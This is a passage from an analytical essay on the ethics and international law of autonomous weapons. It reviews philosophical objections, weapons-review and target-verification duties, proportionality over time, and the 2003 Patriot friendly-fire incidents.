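A gun that destroys an incoming missile normally kills nobody, so neither Asaro's argument nor Heyns's applies to it. Their implications are less clear when the same gun fires at a crewed aircraft. Asaro lists some automatic defences, along with mines and certain guided missiles, as precursors of the weapons he wants to ban. He would let negotiators discuss exemptions for borderline cases such as anti-ballistic missile defences and supervised systems.

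Heyns classed Phalanx, its land-based version and the Harpy as less than fully autonomous, although all three fit the definition he adopted. He distinguished automatic machines, which work in predictable surroundings, from autonomous ones, which can work in open surroundings. The label "automatic" fits a gun firing over the sea much better than a Harpy circling over enemy territory. Heyns's remark that delegation removes a moment of deliberation "in those cases where it may be feasible" is a better defence of the gun, because a crew with only a few seconds to act has little time to deliberate anyway.

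A captain who fires a homing torpedo at a frigate has decided to attack the people aboard, and the torpedo's homing carries out that decision. A CAPTOR mine could attack a submarine months after an aircraft had laid it, without anyone having decided to attack that submarine's crew. Taken literally, Asaro's principle rules out the mine, as well as a Harpy that finds a radar by itself and kills the people operating it.

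### Respect between enemies

The Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow thinks autonomous weapons could become quite reliable in some settings, such as submarine warfare or attacks on air defences. In *Robots and Respect* (2016), he therefore looks for an objection that would hold even if they made no mistakes. He starts from a 1972 essay by the American philosopher Thomas Nagel, who held that anything a person intentionally does to another, even in war, must be "aimed at him as a subject". Shooting at an enemy soldier can meet this condition, because the attacker responds to that soldier as someone taking part in the fighting.

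Sparrow considers but largely gives up the argument that a robot cannot have such a relationship with anyone, so its victims die without respect. If the robot is a tool, the relationship is between the officer who launches it and the people the officer intends to kill. The officer doesn't know who they are, but neither does an officer who launches a cruise missile at a set of coordinates, and someone who lays a mine cannot know.

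His final argument relies on what people take respect to mean:

1. Even in war, people must treat their enemies in a way that is compatible with respect for their humanity.
2. What counts as respect depends partly on shared social understandings.
3. Most people feel that sending a robot to kill someone expresses profound disrespect for that person's life.
4. Therefore using autonomous weapons to kill people is wrong in itself, which is enough to justify a treaty against them.

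Sparrow supports this with the example of mutilating corpses. Mutilation causes a dead soldier no suffering, yet it is a war crime because of the disrespect it expresses. Societies differ over what counts as mutilation, but the duty to respect the dead varies much less.

The argument also lets Sparrow answer Schmitt's comparison of bullets fired by soldiers and by machines. An officer who sends out an autonomous aircraft uses the aircraft itself to kill, since the officer does not fire its missiles. One can therefore ask whether using the aircraft is respectful, whatever weapons it carries.

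Sparrow admits that appealing to convention makes the case against these weapons much weaker than their critics might like. The evidence for the convention is mainly a public opinion survey, and opinions change. In a note he accepts that revulsion may fade if armies adopt the weapons, as it did with artillery and submarines, and that the argument would then fail. This is a problem for anyone who calls the weapons evil in themselves. A widely shared feeling is a reason to avoid an act, but other reasons can usually outweigh it, and saving many civilian lives could well do so.

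Sparrow's definition covers only weapons complex enough that, even when they work perfectly, some uncertainty remains about what they will attack and why. It excludes the Phalanx naval gun as merely automatic, since a captain on the open sea knows fairly well why it will fire. Homing torpedoes have been familiar since the 1940s and provoke little comparable revulsion, so the appeal to shared feeling gives little reason to object to them.

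Mines are different, since many people do find them repugnant. Sparrow observes that comparing autonomous weapons with mines and other anonymous ways of killing may make people more uneasy about the older weapons. But he thinks it may look illogical to reject autonomous weapons only because they kill anonymously while the others are still tolerated in ethical thinking about war.

### Killing for the right reasons

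Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015) raise two objections in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*. One is that nobody can reduce moral judgement to a list of rules, so a machine that follows rules will make moral mistakes. These differ from factual mistakes, such as taking a mop for a rifle, because a weapon could identify everything in a room correctly and still attack when it should not.

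The objection that ethics can't be turned into a list of rules has lost some force since 2015, because much current software learns from examples instead of following rules that engineers write out. Such software may still judge badly.

Their other objection would apply even to a machine that always reached the right verdict:

1. Someone who kills in war ought to do so for the right reasons, for instance because the target is a fighter and the attack serves a just aim.
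2. A machine has no reasons, because nothing matters to it.
3. Therefore something that morality requires is missing when a machine selects whom to kill, even if it kills exactly the people a good soldier would have killed.

They illustrate this with two soldiers who break no rules. One is a racist who enlists to kill members of a group he hates, but attacks only lawful targets. The other is a sociopath who is unmoved by moral considerations. Most people would find it disturbing to send either to war, even if the casualties were the same. Armies can't screen out every sociopath, but Purves and colleagues think a state policy of deploying large numbers of them would be much worse, and they liken the use of autonomous weapons to such a policy.

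They think a machine's lack of reasons always counts against using it, but that other considerations can outweigh this, for example if the machine made far fewer moral and practical mistakes than soldiers do. Heyns did not accept that such considerations could justify using the weapons.

Purves and colleagues do not count the Phalanx gun among the weapons they mean, though they say their arguments also apply to many weapons with less autonomy. Nobody needs a moral reason to destroy a missile, so the objection does not apply to the gun in its usual role. An officer who fires a torpedo at a chosen warship can also have the right reasons for attacking it.

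They discuss an imagined mine that can tell soldiers from civilians. It would select whom to kill without acting for the right reasons, so it faces an objection that doesn't apply to an ordinary mine. They add that it would still be better in one respect, because it would spare civilians. This comparison shows a difficulty with the argument, since an ordinary mine has no reasons either and avoids the objection only because it makes no selection. The argument also gives no clear point at which detecting a target becomes selecting one, so it's unclear which of these a CAPTOR mine does when it compares sounds with a library.

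### Does the machine choose anything?

Michael Robillard, in *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* (2018), argues that these objections inconsistently require the weapon to be enough of an agent to make a genuine decision but not enough of one to be responsible for it. If the weapon is an agent, it can have reasons and bear blame. If it isn't, its behaviour results from the decisions of programmers and commanders, who had reasons.

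This criticism works well against the loose claim that the machine decides, because engineers choose the speed limits that a Phalanx gun applies and an officer switches on the automatic mode. But Asaro can restate the objection without attributing a decision to the machine, by saying that the engineers and the officer decided about a category of target and nobody considered the particular people who died. In this form the objection applies equally to a sea mine laid in 1944, so it is difficult to use only against new weapons.

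Susanne Burri's *What Is the Moral Problem with Killer Robots?* (2017) examines and rejects four arguments that a targeting decision is flawed simply because a machine made it. The wrong is indeed hard to locate. If a soldier and an autonomous weapon would each kill the same enemy fighter at the same moment with the same kind of bullet, the fighter loses no more in one case than in the other. Defenders of the right-reasons argument can reply that something is wrong when a racist soldier kills, even though the victims lose no more than other casualties. But the racist soldier acts from hatred, whereas a weapon has no motive, and it is not obvious that the absence of a motive should disturb anyone as much as a vicious one.

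Jenkins and Purves, two of the philosophers behind the right-reasons argument, criticised Sparrow in a reply with the same main title, *Robots and Respect* (2016). They called the distinction between autonomous weapons and widely accepted ones "illusory" in terms of respect. Shelling a trench shows no more respect for the soldiers in it than using a munition that searches for them. They also argued that if an army may send soldiers on a mission, sending autonomous weapons that would probably kill fewer civilians is consistent with an ordinary understanding of respect.

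Sharkey (2018) accepts that autonomous weapons are objectionable but argues that other weapons and technologies also compromise dignity, and that the concept is ambiguous. She therefore advises opponents to combine several kinds of objection. *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons: Put Human Dignity First* instead emphasises dignity. Better software may remove an objection based on poor target recognition, but it would not remove one based on dignity. However, the dignity objection also needs more defence, since opponents can't point to wrecked buses or dead civilians as evidence for it.

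*Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity* calls the usual position "Prohibitionism" and sets it out in three steps: using the weapons without meaningful human control violates dignity, it is therefore morally wrong, and it should therefore be illegal. Even someone who accepts the moral claim can doubt the last step, because states do not outlaw everything that is wrong.

Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller defended some autonomous weapons in *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016). They judge a weapon by whether it distributes risk fairly. Armies already use weapons that sometimes go astray, and people accept this if the risk to civilians is low enough and the attack has a good enough purpose. Simpson and Müller think that some autonomous weapons will meet the same standard and that governments have a duty to regulate how such weapons are designed and manufactured.

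An essay on the ICRC's blog, *The machines must not choose who dies* (2026), rejects this way of thinking. It argues that talk of acceptable risk can hide what people are really deciding, and that the person who authorises the weapon never has to "look the killing in the eye". A submarine crew whose torpedo sinks a ship several kilometres away doesn't have to either. The objection is more persuasive at large scale, because one order could release weapons that kill thousands of people whom nobody has considered.

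Some critics doubt that removing people from the act of killing is a loss. The Strategy Bridge's *Respect for Persons and the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons* asks whether dehumanising war is bad if it reduces cruelty and pain. One reply, in *Crimes of Dispassion* (2023), is that autonomous weapons dehumanise the people who use them as well as their targets, because killing becomes an authorised routine and the technology wears down moral restraint. This argument is partly a prediction about how armies will behave, and it has little bearing on a gun that shoots at missiles.

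Bain (2026), in *Just War Tradition and Ethical Frameworks*, a US Army symposium paper, argues that the established ethics of war is adequate for the new weapons. That does not settle the dispute, because both Sparrow and Purves and colleagues draw on the same tradition but interpret it differently. Bain lists right intention among the conditions for going to war, while Purves and colleagues apply it to individual acts of killing.

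### The campaign and the Holy See

Human Rights Watch co-founded the Stop Killer Robots campaign in 2013. In a statement to a UN meeting, Human Rights Watch (2025) argued that autonomous weapons would undermine the human rights principles of dignity and non-discrimination. It was also concerned that police use of such weapons could make people afraid to attend peaceful protests.

The campaign first called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. According to *Ethical and legal case against autonomy in weapons systems*, it later shifted its emphasis to meaningful human control. The change is smaller than it looks, because some of the moral arguments support interpreting that control very strictly.

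Stop Killer Robots' August briefing, *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), calls for a ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons and for general rules on meaningful human control. It criticises the Geneva talks for not addressing weapons that target people, and warns that the focus on legal compliance could make human control seem less important. It does not mention ship guns or missile defences. The proposed ban would presumably not cover them, because they are built to hit objects, but their users would still have to show meaningful control.

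The Holy See, the governing body of the Catholic Church, has for some years opposed letting machines choose whom to kill, and it takes part in the Geneva talks as a party to the convention. Pope Francis said in 2024 that "no machine should ever choose to take the life of a human being". Pope Leo XIV wrote in his first encyclical, in May 2026, that the decision to use lethal force must remain under responsible human control, according to Human Rights Watch's *Vatican Urges Strict Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in War* (2026).

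In November 2026 the Holy See gave the Review Conference a paper with a fuller argument. It argued that machines can "make only calculations" (quoted in Payne, *Vatican To UN Weapons Conference*, 2026), whereas moral judgement involves conscience, personal responsibility and recognising others as people, so people should not entrust irreversible decisions about life and death to machines. Vatican News' *Santa Sede* reports that the paper treats compliance with international humanitarian law as necessary but insufficient, because compliance does not settle whether anyone may delegate lethal force at all. The paper appeals to the Martens clause on this point.

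The Holy See wants a moratorium on developing and using lethal autonomous weapons until states agree on binding rules. It also wants a clear ban on systems that target people or that can be expected to cause accidental casualties.

### What holders want done with existing weapons

The campaign's proposal would change relatively little in most navies. It would prohibit the anti-personnel mines that some states still use, and would prevent South Korea from letting its border sentry guns fire at people by themselves. Torpedoes, Iron Dome and ship guns could remain in service if people kept meaningful control of them. The Harpy might also be allowed, because it targets radars.

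Asaro's principle is stricter because it requires a human decision about the people who may die in each attack. Navies would have to give up mines that sink crewed ships. Armies could use the Harpy NG only in its supervised mode, and the operator would have to make a real decision about each target.

The Holy See's position seems the hardest for defensive systems to meet. According to Vatican News, the Holy See insists in its paper that nominal supervision is not real control when operations move too fast for people to intervene. Read literally, this means that a tank crew has no real control over Trophy, and a ship's crew may have none over Phalanx during a fast raid. The proposed ban on systems likely to cause accidental casualties might cover Iron Dome when it intercepts rockets above houses. The Holy See may not intend either result, since it welcomes artificial intelligence for early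 warning and the protection of civilians in the same paper.

Sparrow's argument and that of Purves and colleagues would restrict most old weapons less, but neither settles whether a ship's gun may fire on its own at an approaching aircraft with a pilot. The Phalanx gun may treat a low, fast jet as a threat, so a captain cannot reliably set it to fire only at missiles. A rule that no machine may determine who dies would require a sailor to approve every shot that might hit a crewed aircraft. Asaro is sensibly willing to consider exemptions for missile defences, but these would make the rule depend on how urgent the threat is and how likely the gun is to kill someone. Anyone who holds the view and refuses any exemption has to accept that a ship may sink because its crew could not approve the shots in time.

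## How compliance is assessed, and when a human must judge the target

Even people who accept some autonomous weapons disagree about who must check that a target is lawful, and when. Armed forces have lawyers and engineers examine a new weapon before fielding it, and officers assess each attack before launching it. Assessing an attack is harder when the weapon finds its own target, because the officer does not yet know what it will hit.

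### The weapons review

Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, member states that study, develop, buy or adopt a new weapon must determine whether its use would break international law in some or all circumstances. The reviewer considers the weapon's normal or expected use and asks much the same questions about any weapon: whether a treaty bans the type, whether it causes unnecessary suffering, whether users can aim it at a specific military objective, and whether they can limit its effects.

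Reviewers of the Harpy, an Israeli munition that circles and dives at radars, would probably settle the first two points quickly, because no treaty bans such munitions and the Harpy carries an ordinary explosive warhead. They would spend most of their effort on the other two.

The ICRC lists four things that determine how well an autonomous weapon performs here. The target profile has to describe only military objectives. The sensor has to detect the features in the profile, the software or fuse has to respond to them correctly, and the strike has to land where the weapon aimed it.

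Failures at these points do different kinds of harm. If the sensor misses a radar, the radar survives and nobody else is hurt, but if the software misidentifies an object, the weapon accurately hits something it should never have attacked. A single success rate from a test range combines these failures, so a reviewer needs to know how often each one happens.

Measuring the rate of wrong matches takes many tests because wrong matches are meant to be rare. Suppose testers show a seeker 300 different civilian trucks and it matches none of them. If its true error rate were 1 in 100, it would get through 300 trucks without a mistake only about 5 per cent of the time, so the testers can be fairly confident that the rate is lower. To have the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, they need about 3,000 trucks without a mistake. The tests also have to vary the make and load of the trucks,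 the viewing angle and the weather, because results from one truck on one afternoon may not hold in other conditions.

Even a good test somewhat overstates a weapon's performance, because hacking and decoys are more common in war than in testing. The ICRC adds that a weapon may interact with other weapons in unforeseen ways. A review can cover some of this. Crews who use laser-guided bombs already have to know that smoke can block the laser, and the ICRC thinks users of an autonomous weapon need similar knowledge of its sensors and software.

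### Who reviews, and what they review

In a paper on Article 36, SIPRI (2017) reported that "only a very limited number of states" were known to have a formal review procedure. Article 36 gives no guidance on how to organise one. It also doesn't oblige states to publish the results, so outsiders can usually read the procedure but not the findings.

Several states have published their procedures. Sari cites rules or guidance from Australia, Belgium, Denmark, Estonia and Germany. Germany's 2016 instruction appears in a parliamentary paper, and Belgium and Denmark issued theirs in 2018. The United States has not joined the protocol, but its army and air force have review regulations.

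Review procedures differ on what counts as the weapon. Australia's 2024 guide defines a weapon as any device, "whether tangible or intangible", designed or intended to cause injury or damage, which leaves room for reviewing software. Australia and Denmark treat the delivery mechanisms a weapon needs as part of the weapon system, while the American naval handbook excludes launch and delivery platforms. Two states could therefore buy the same weapon but review different equipment, and this matters more when the weapon depends on sensors mounted elsewhere.

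The ICRC says that a state must review a weapon again after any modification that alters its function or effects, including a change in how it selects or engages targets. Retraining a bomb's image recognition software would require a new review, but replacing a navigation chip with an equivalent one normally would not.

Armed forces often add signals to a radar-hunting munition's library as they discover new enemy radars. Each addition changes what the weapon will attack, so on a literal reading each one requires a legal review, which in wartime might mean one every week. A workable solution would be for the original review to approve a procedure that limits the kinds of emitter technicians may add and requires a check against civilian radars, such as those at airports. A new kind of sensor or a new class of target would still need another legal review.

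No such procedure would help with a weapon that keeps learning after launch, because the weapon that attacks would no longer be the one the reviewers tested. In an April 2026 summary quoted in JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them*, the chair of the Geneva expert group addressed this by asking states to ensure that a system cannot significantly modify its own mission parameters.

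### The same seeker on a road and at sea

A review can establish how a weapon behaves in general, but the officer using it has to judge a particular place and time. The figures below are invented to show how much the place matters.

Suppose an officer sends out munitions whose seekers recognise 95 per cent of targets and wrongly match 1 per cent of other objects. In a valley with 10 rocket launchers and 1,000 trucks, they will match 9.5 launchers and 10 trucks on average. In a stretch of sea with 10 warships and 10 other vessels, they will match 9.5 warships and 0.1 other vessels on average at the same error rates.

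The share of matches that are correct depends on the two error rates and on the mixture of objects in the area:

correct share = (0.95 × targets) ÷ (0.95 × targets + 0.01 × other objects)

This means 49 per cent of matches are correct in the valley and 99 per cent at sea. Half the matches are wrong once there are 95 other vehicles for each launcher. The officer can't change the seeker but can often change the mix of vehicles it searches. If only 50 trucks use the valley at three in the morning, a search at that hour would make, on average, 9.5 correct matches and 0.5 wrong ones, so 95 per cent would be correct.

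States and specialists disagree about how certain an attacker must be that a target is lawful. In the national manuals Sari compares, Norway allows an attack only if the target is more likely than not to be lawful. France and Spain require reasonable certainty, Britain treats a person as a civilian if there is "substantial doubt", and the United States requires an honest belief based on more than speculation. The ICRC's older commentary on the protocol says that even slight doubt obliges the attacker to seek more information, but many specialists reject this as unrealistic because information in war is seldom complete.

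Under the Norwegian standard, sending the munitions into the valley would narrowly fail with 1,000 trucks there and narrowly pass, at 51 per cent, with 900. It's hard to believe that the lawfulness of an attack should depend on a hundred trucks, and no manual includes instructions for officers to calculate it this way. "Reasonable certainty" has no official numerical threshold. If it meant 95 per cent, the seeker's rate of wrong matches in the busy valley would have to fall to 1 in 2,000, and testers would have to try it on about 6,000 trucks without a mistake to show that it had.

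Sari, following an argument by Michael Schmitt and Michael Schauss, thinks the certainty required for an attack should rise with the harm a mistake would do and fall with the military importance of the target, rather than being fixed. This is sensible advice for a person looking at one object, but it is harder to apply to a munition. Somebody has to program how closely an object must match the target profile before launch, and the same setting then applies to every object the munition encounters.

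The match score is also easy to misread. A score of 95 per cent means that an object closely resembles the launchers in the stored profile, not that it has a 95 per cent chance of being a launcher. That chance also depends on how many trucks are nearby, so a threshold that an officer set responsibly at sea may be reckless on a road, where trucks are common.

Errors are spread unevenly across types of object. A seeker with a 1 per cent error rate on the test range may mistake one model of truck for a launcher almost every time and never confuse the others. If a haulage firm keeps a fleet of that model in the attack area, the error rate there will be much higher than 1 per cent. An enemy may also disguise launchers as trucks, so that the seeker recognises fewer of them, or set out decoys to use up munitions.

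The ICRC applies a stricter test than the manuals do. It considers an attack indiscriminate if the user activates a weapon against, for example, troop carriers in a place where civilian vehicles could reasonably be expected to trigger it. An attack in the valley plainly fails this test. The stretch of sea is less clear. If each of ten vessels has a 1 per cent chance of being wrongly matched, the chance of at least one wrong match is nearly 10 per cent, and the ICRC doesn't state how small a risk an officer may accept.

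The law requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that their targets are military. At the conference that negotiated the protocol in the 1970s, states chose this standard over a duty to "ensure" that targets were military, which Britain called unrealistic. A wrong match does not by itself show that an officer broke the law, but an officer who never asked how many trucks used the valley has hardly done everything feasible.

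### The four parts of verifying a target

The duty to do everything feasible comes from Article 57 of the protocol, and it also binds states that have not joined, as customary law. Those who plan or decide upon an attack must verify that "the objectives to be attacked" are military objectives. Sari divides this into four parts, which are easiest to see in an ordinary air strike on a headquarters:

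- Planners gather information, such as aerial photographs and intercepted calls.
- They assess how reliable it is, for example by checking its age and whether independent sources agree.
- A commander, with legal advice, characterises the building in law, which means deciding whether it is a military objective.
- Just before the strike, the crew singles out the object by confirming that the building in front of them is the one in the file.

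The last part is necessary because the file may be weeks old. In the British manual's example, an enemy headquarters stops being a target once the unit has moved out. Sari also relies on court decisions. At the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, the defence of the Bosnian Serb general Dragomir Milošević argued that attacks were justified because the zones where they took place were military in character. The appeal judges rejected this argument and looked at who had been attacked in each incident.

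When a weapon finds its own targets, people and the machine share these four parts. The table is based on Sari's division for the Harpy and for a SPICE-250 glide bomb that searches an area instead of attacking a target the pilot has assigned.

| Part of the duty | Harpy | SPICE-250 searching an area |
|---|---|---|
| Gather information | People compile a library of enemy radar signals, and the munition's receiver picks up signals in flight | People build profiles of the vehicle types, and the bomb's camera finds objects in flight |
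| Assess its reliability | People set how close a match must be, and the munition measures each match | People set the confidence required, and the software scores each object |
| Characterise in law | People decide before launch that hostile air-defence radars are military objectives | People decide before launch which types of vehicle are military objectives |
| Single out the object | The munition does this when it matches one radar and dives | The bomb does this when it ranks its matches, follows one and confirms it before impact |

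The bomb has a harder task than the Harpy, partly because a vehicle's appearance is a less direct guide than a radar signal. The bomb must also follow a moving vehicle from detection to impact, whereas the Harpy dives as soon as it has a match. If the bomb loses the vehicle behind trees and picks up another, nobody has verified the second vehicle.

Sari also worries about software that learns. If engineers train it before the flight and it doesn't change afterwards, it applies a legal category that people have chosen, but if it adjusts its own profile or threshold, it partly changes that category. The third part of the duty then starts to pass to the machine as well.

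### Must people finish judging before launch?

The ICRC holds that people must determine whether an attack is lawful and cannot delegate this to a machine. Nobody intervenes once an autonomous weapon is running, so the people responsible must make that judgement before activating it. They must be satisfied that every strike the weapon might make will be lawful, whatever triggers it, throughout the area and period in which it operates.

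Additional Protocol I does not state when an attack begins, which matters for these weapons because activation and impact can be hours apart. A Harpy launched at noon might reach its search area at one o'clock, detect a radar at ten past two and hit it two minutes later. Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac describe two ways of fixing the start of the attack. Under the first, it starts when a person or object comes into direct danger, which could be when the munition starts comparing signals with its library, identifies a possible target, or selects one. Under the second, it starts with the act that sets the process in motion, which is activation. The 1996 mines protocol seems to take the second approach, since it treats laying a mine much as the general rules treat an attack, and the ICRC cites it in support of that approach.

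If the attack began at noon, the crew needed up-to-date information then, but if it began at ten past two, the law required a judgement when nobody was in a position to make one. The United States argued in 2019 that activating a weapon might not by itself be an attack. Boulanin and colleagues also ask when an attack ends. Sending the weapon a new target profile in flight may start a new attack that needs a fresh assessment, while resuming a suspended attack may not.

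Sari rejects the ICRC's conclusion because of the fourth part of the duty. At noon the crew can know that hostile radars are lawful targets, but they do not yet have a particular radar to check. Only the munition can single one out, and only after launch. The crew therefore cannot complete the duty before activation, and the machine has to perform part of it. If the law reserved the whole duty for people, no autonomous weapon could be used lawfully. A few scholars accept that result, but the ICRC doesn't, since it wants to prohibit only some of these weapons.

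In a shorter version for the Lieber Institute, Sari also accuses the ICRC of inconsistency. In its paper, the ICRC opposes classifying objects as military objectives in advance, because this would remove the duty to keep checking a target, and it wants information collected during an attack as far as feasible. Sari argues that if the attack starts at activation and no person takes part afterwards, only the machine can do that checking.

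In its paper, the ICRC considers it unsafe to classify targets in advance, with a partial exception for things that are military by nature, such as radars and tanks. It would therefore allow autonomous weapons only against these targets.

The ICRC's best reply to the main argument is that a person can judge all the members of a group without knowing which one the weapon will hit. If an officer has good reason to believe that only enemy warships are in a closed stretch of sea, the officer has already lawfully judged whichever ship the torpedo finds. Finding the ship is then a technical task, like a fuse detecting a hull. The ICRC's proposed limits on targets, area and time are meant to let an officer honestly make such a judgement.

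Sari's best answer is that such a judgement covers only what really belongs to the group. Unless nothing else in the area could match, something must still distinguish launchers from lorries after the officer has made it. He also doubts that the technical and the legal can be separated here, because comparing a signal with a library to a required level of confidence is what reliability assessment means under the duty.

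The two sides disagree less about the Harpy than they appear to. Both expect people to decide in advance that hostile radars are lawful targets, and both expect the munition to find one. They describe the munition's part differently, but crews would act much the same if either side conceded. Both also accept that a person must check the target when that is feasible and would be more reliable.

Sari and the ICRC disagree about what a better machine might be allowed to do. Sari thinks nothing in Article 57 stops an attacker from handing over all four parts, including the legal one, if the system is reliable enough and the military benefit outweighs any likely harm to civilians. For example, software might detect men loading ammunition onto a farmer's truck and classify the truck as a military objective. Sari would ask how often the software is right. The ICRC would require a person to make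 that judgement about that truck, however accurate the software was.

Sari's reading of the text is stronger, because Article 57 specifies who owes the duty but not what tools they may use. But he goes too far in claiming that the French version, "ceux qui préparent ou décident une attaque", need not refer only to human beings. A munition doesn't plan or decide on an attack in any ordinary sense, and his argument doesn't depend on this claim, because he agrees that the duty falls on people. Tim McFarland of the University of Queensland, quoted in JURIST, likewise finds no rule that necessarily precludes "a degree of reliance on machines", although the commentary itself places such views outside the prevailing opinion.

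The ICRC's position is stronger on the rule about doubt. The protocol requires an attacker who doubts whether a person or an object such as a house or school is civilian to presume that it is. The legal scholar Damian Copeland, whom Sari cites, argues that words like "doubt" and "recognise" describe human thinking, so a state could reasonably reserve such tasks for people. Sari replies that a weapon that holds its fire below a set score gives effect to the presumption. But a low score is a poor substitute for doubt, because image software can give a high score to something quite unlike anything in its training, whereas a person is more likely to notice that a vehicle is unfamiliar.

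Governments are similarly divided. According to Boulanin and colleagues, some states treat automating these judgements as a technical problem, which engineers may solve for simple targets in simple places. They cite papers by the United States and Russia, among others. Switzerland, the Non-Aligned Movement and a group that included Austria and Brazil thought the rules require human evaluation however good the technology becomes.

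The Geneva group's June 2026 draft required "ensuring assessment of legal obligations by a human", which could mean that a person must be accountable for the assessment or that a person must carry it out. Sari urged the group to choose the first meaning. He argued that requiring a person to carry out every part of verification would outlaw all the weapons the text set out to regulate.

### Proportionality when the surroundings change

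Assessing proportionality means comparing the civilian harm an attacker expects with the military advantage, and both can change while a weapon is in the air. Suppose that once every ten hours, on average, an event in the search area would overturn the attacker's assessment, such as the arrival of a column of refugees. If such an event is equally likely at any moment, the chance that none has happened after t hours is e^(−t/10). After 30 seconds, about as long as a ship's gun might need to deal with a missile, the chance is 99.9 per cent. After the 2.5 hours that a Harpy can search, it is 78 per cent, and after the nine hours of the newer Harpy NG it is 41 per cent. The rate of one event every ten hours is invented, and the rate in a town would be much higher.

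The location of the strike also matters. Suppose an enemy can park a mobile radar at any of 20 sites within a Harpy's search area. Eighteen are in empty country, one is beside a farmhouse where four people live, and one is beside a school with 60 children. If the radar is equally likely to be at any site, and a strike would kill everyone next to it, the expected toll is (4 + 60) ÷ 20, or 3.2 deaths. An officer might weigh 3.2 deaths against one radar and approve the launch, even though a strike beside the school would kill 60 children.

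The ICRC's method rules out this averaging because every possible strike has to be proportionate by itself, including the one beside the school. The officer would have to leave that site out of the search area, or launch at five in the morning and make sure the search ended before lessons began. The officer would also have to consider the farmhouse, where an earlier launch would increase the danger because the family would be at home.

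Sari argues that the proportionality rule does not apply until the weapon has selected a particular object, because nobody can weigh the harm before knowing where the strike will land. He sees three ways to comply after that point. The weapon could send its sensor data to a person, who makes the assessment, but this is slow. It could make the assessment itself, but he accepts the common view that current systems can't make such judgements. Or it could break off the attack whenever civilians or civilian property might be harmed.

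None of these is available to a basic Harpy, which cannot detect a school, let alone break off an attack because of one. Unless an operator is supervising a newer version, the only safeguards are the area and hours that people set before launch. Sari insists that the duty continues after activation and that a weapon must be equipped for whatever tasks people give it. If so, a crew should send a Harpy only where no strike could raise a question of proportionality, which is close to the ICRC's proposed limit to places without civilians.

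A munition with a camera could also hold off if people appeared near the target, and Schmitt's suggestion that officers set a low limit on civilian harm for each type of target could apply here too. But breaking off only for people would not be enough, because damage to houses, cars and crops also counts as civilian harm. In a town, almost any explosion damages something civilian, so a weapon that broke off whenever it would cause such damage would rarely attack. Sari regards this as a serious drawback, but it is a fairly good result for civilians, and it would leave attacks in towns to weapons that people aim.

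The military advantage can also shrink. A force may send radar-hunting munitions to protect bombers that will cross the area between one and two in the morning. Destroying a radar at half past one may save an aircrew. Destroying it at eight, after the bombers have landed, brings the smaller advantage that the radar cannot be used next time. The ICRC notes that the value of destroying identical objects varies with the wider military situation, and that only a concrete and direct advantage counts. Ending the search when the raid ends avoids most of this difficulty, even if the munition has fuel for several more hours.

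In the ICRC's view, a self-deactivation mechanism does not by itself satisfy the duty to take precautions, and a weapon's speed does not excuse failing to stop it if the attacker could have used another weapon that allowed a person to step in. The duty to warn civilians where circumstances permit can also limit the use of these weapons, because a crew that doesn't know where its munition will strike has trouble warning the people there. Sari gives more weight to the burden on the attacker. He would accept leaving verification to the machine where a person's involvement would slow the attack so much that the advantage disappeared, as it might with a launcher that fires and drives off within minutes.

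## Whether a supervising human really controls the weapon

Many defensive weapons have an operator who can stop them while they run. That operator controls the weapon only if they can notice that it is about to hit the wrong target and stop it in time. The best evidence on whether operators can do this comes from accident inquiries, though these cover only the failures.

### Two Patriot shootdowns in 2003

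At 2.48 am on 23 March 2003, an American Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado that was returning from Iraq, killing both of its crew. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the soldiers were watching for ballistic missiles when their screen showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The system requested an identification code and received no reply. The soldiers had about a minute to decide, and they launched.

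The computer's criteria for recognising such missiles covered many types from around the world, not just those that Iraq might have had. The Tornado's flight path met these criteria as the aircraft began descending to base. The board of inquiry thought the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft if the crew had waited, but the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

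The battery also lacked information because its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The board called this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was isolated, not that it fired by itself.

The Tornado's transponder, which should have answered the request, had a fault that its crew didn't know about. The battery also hadn't loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted identification signal. The board counted this as a contributory factor, although a transponder that had lost power would presumably not have answered on that signal either.

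*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command, which ran the war, concluded that the crew fired in "perceived self-defense" and attributed the misidentification to the transponder. The British board listed eight contributory factors, including the computer's criteria and the crew's training. Its account is more useful here because it explains why soldiers who followed their rules and made the decision themselves still did little more than confirm what the computer displayed.

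On 2 April, Patriot missiles killed Lieutenant Nathan White, a US Navy pilot, in an F/A-18 near Karbala in Iraq. Accounts differ on whether anyone decided to fire. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s and led the laboratory's study of its crews after the war. Hawley (2017) writes in *Patriot Wars* that commanders wanted a second look at each target after the Tornado was shot down. They kept the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so no missile could launch until someone returned a launcher to ready.

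Radar interference then produced a false track of a ballistic missile. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare them. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker found White's jet instead of a ballistic missile.

The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reported a simpler account from Central Command, which found that two batteries and the command centre each mistook the jet for a missile and grew more confident as their reports agreed. The command centre then ordered the launch of two missiles. The published summary did not explain what had misled the operators.

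Hawley's account seems more informative, since his team read the inquiry documents and interviewed people who knew the system. The two accounts may describe the same order, because ordering the launchers ready amounted to ordering them to fire. If the same interference affected several radars, their agreement was a weak check.

An Army board later decided there had been enough evidence to abort the missile in flight. Hawley calls this hindsight bias and doubts that the launch crew knew for certain that they had hit an aircraft.

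American Patriot units made 11 engagements during the invasion, and two of them (18 per cent) mistakenly hit friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, nevertheless judged Patriot a substantial success against missiles. Patriot crews engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they defended, certainly stopping eight and probably stopping the ninth.

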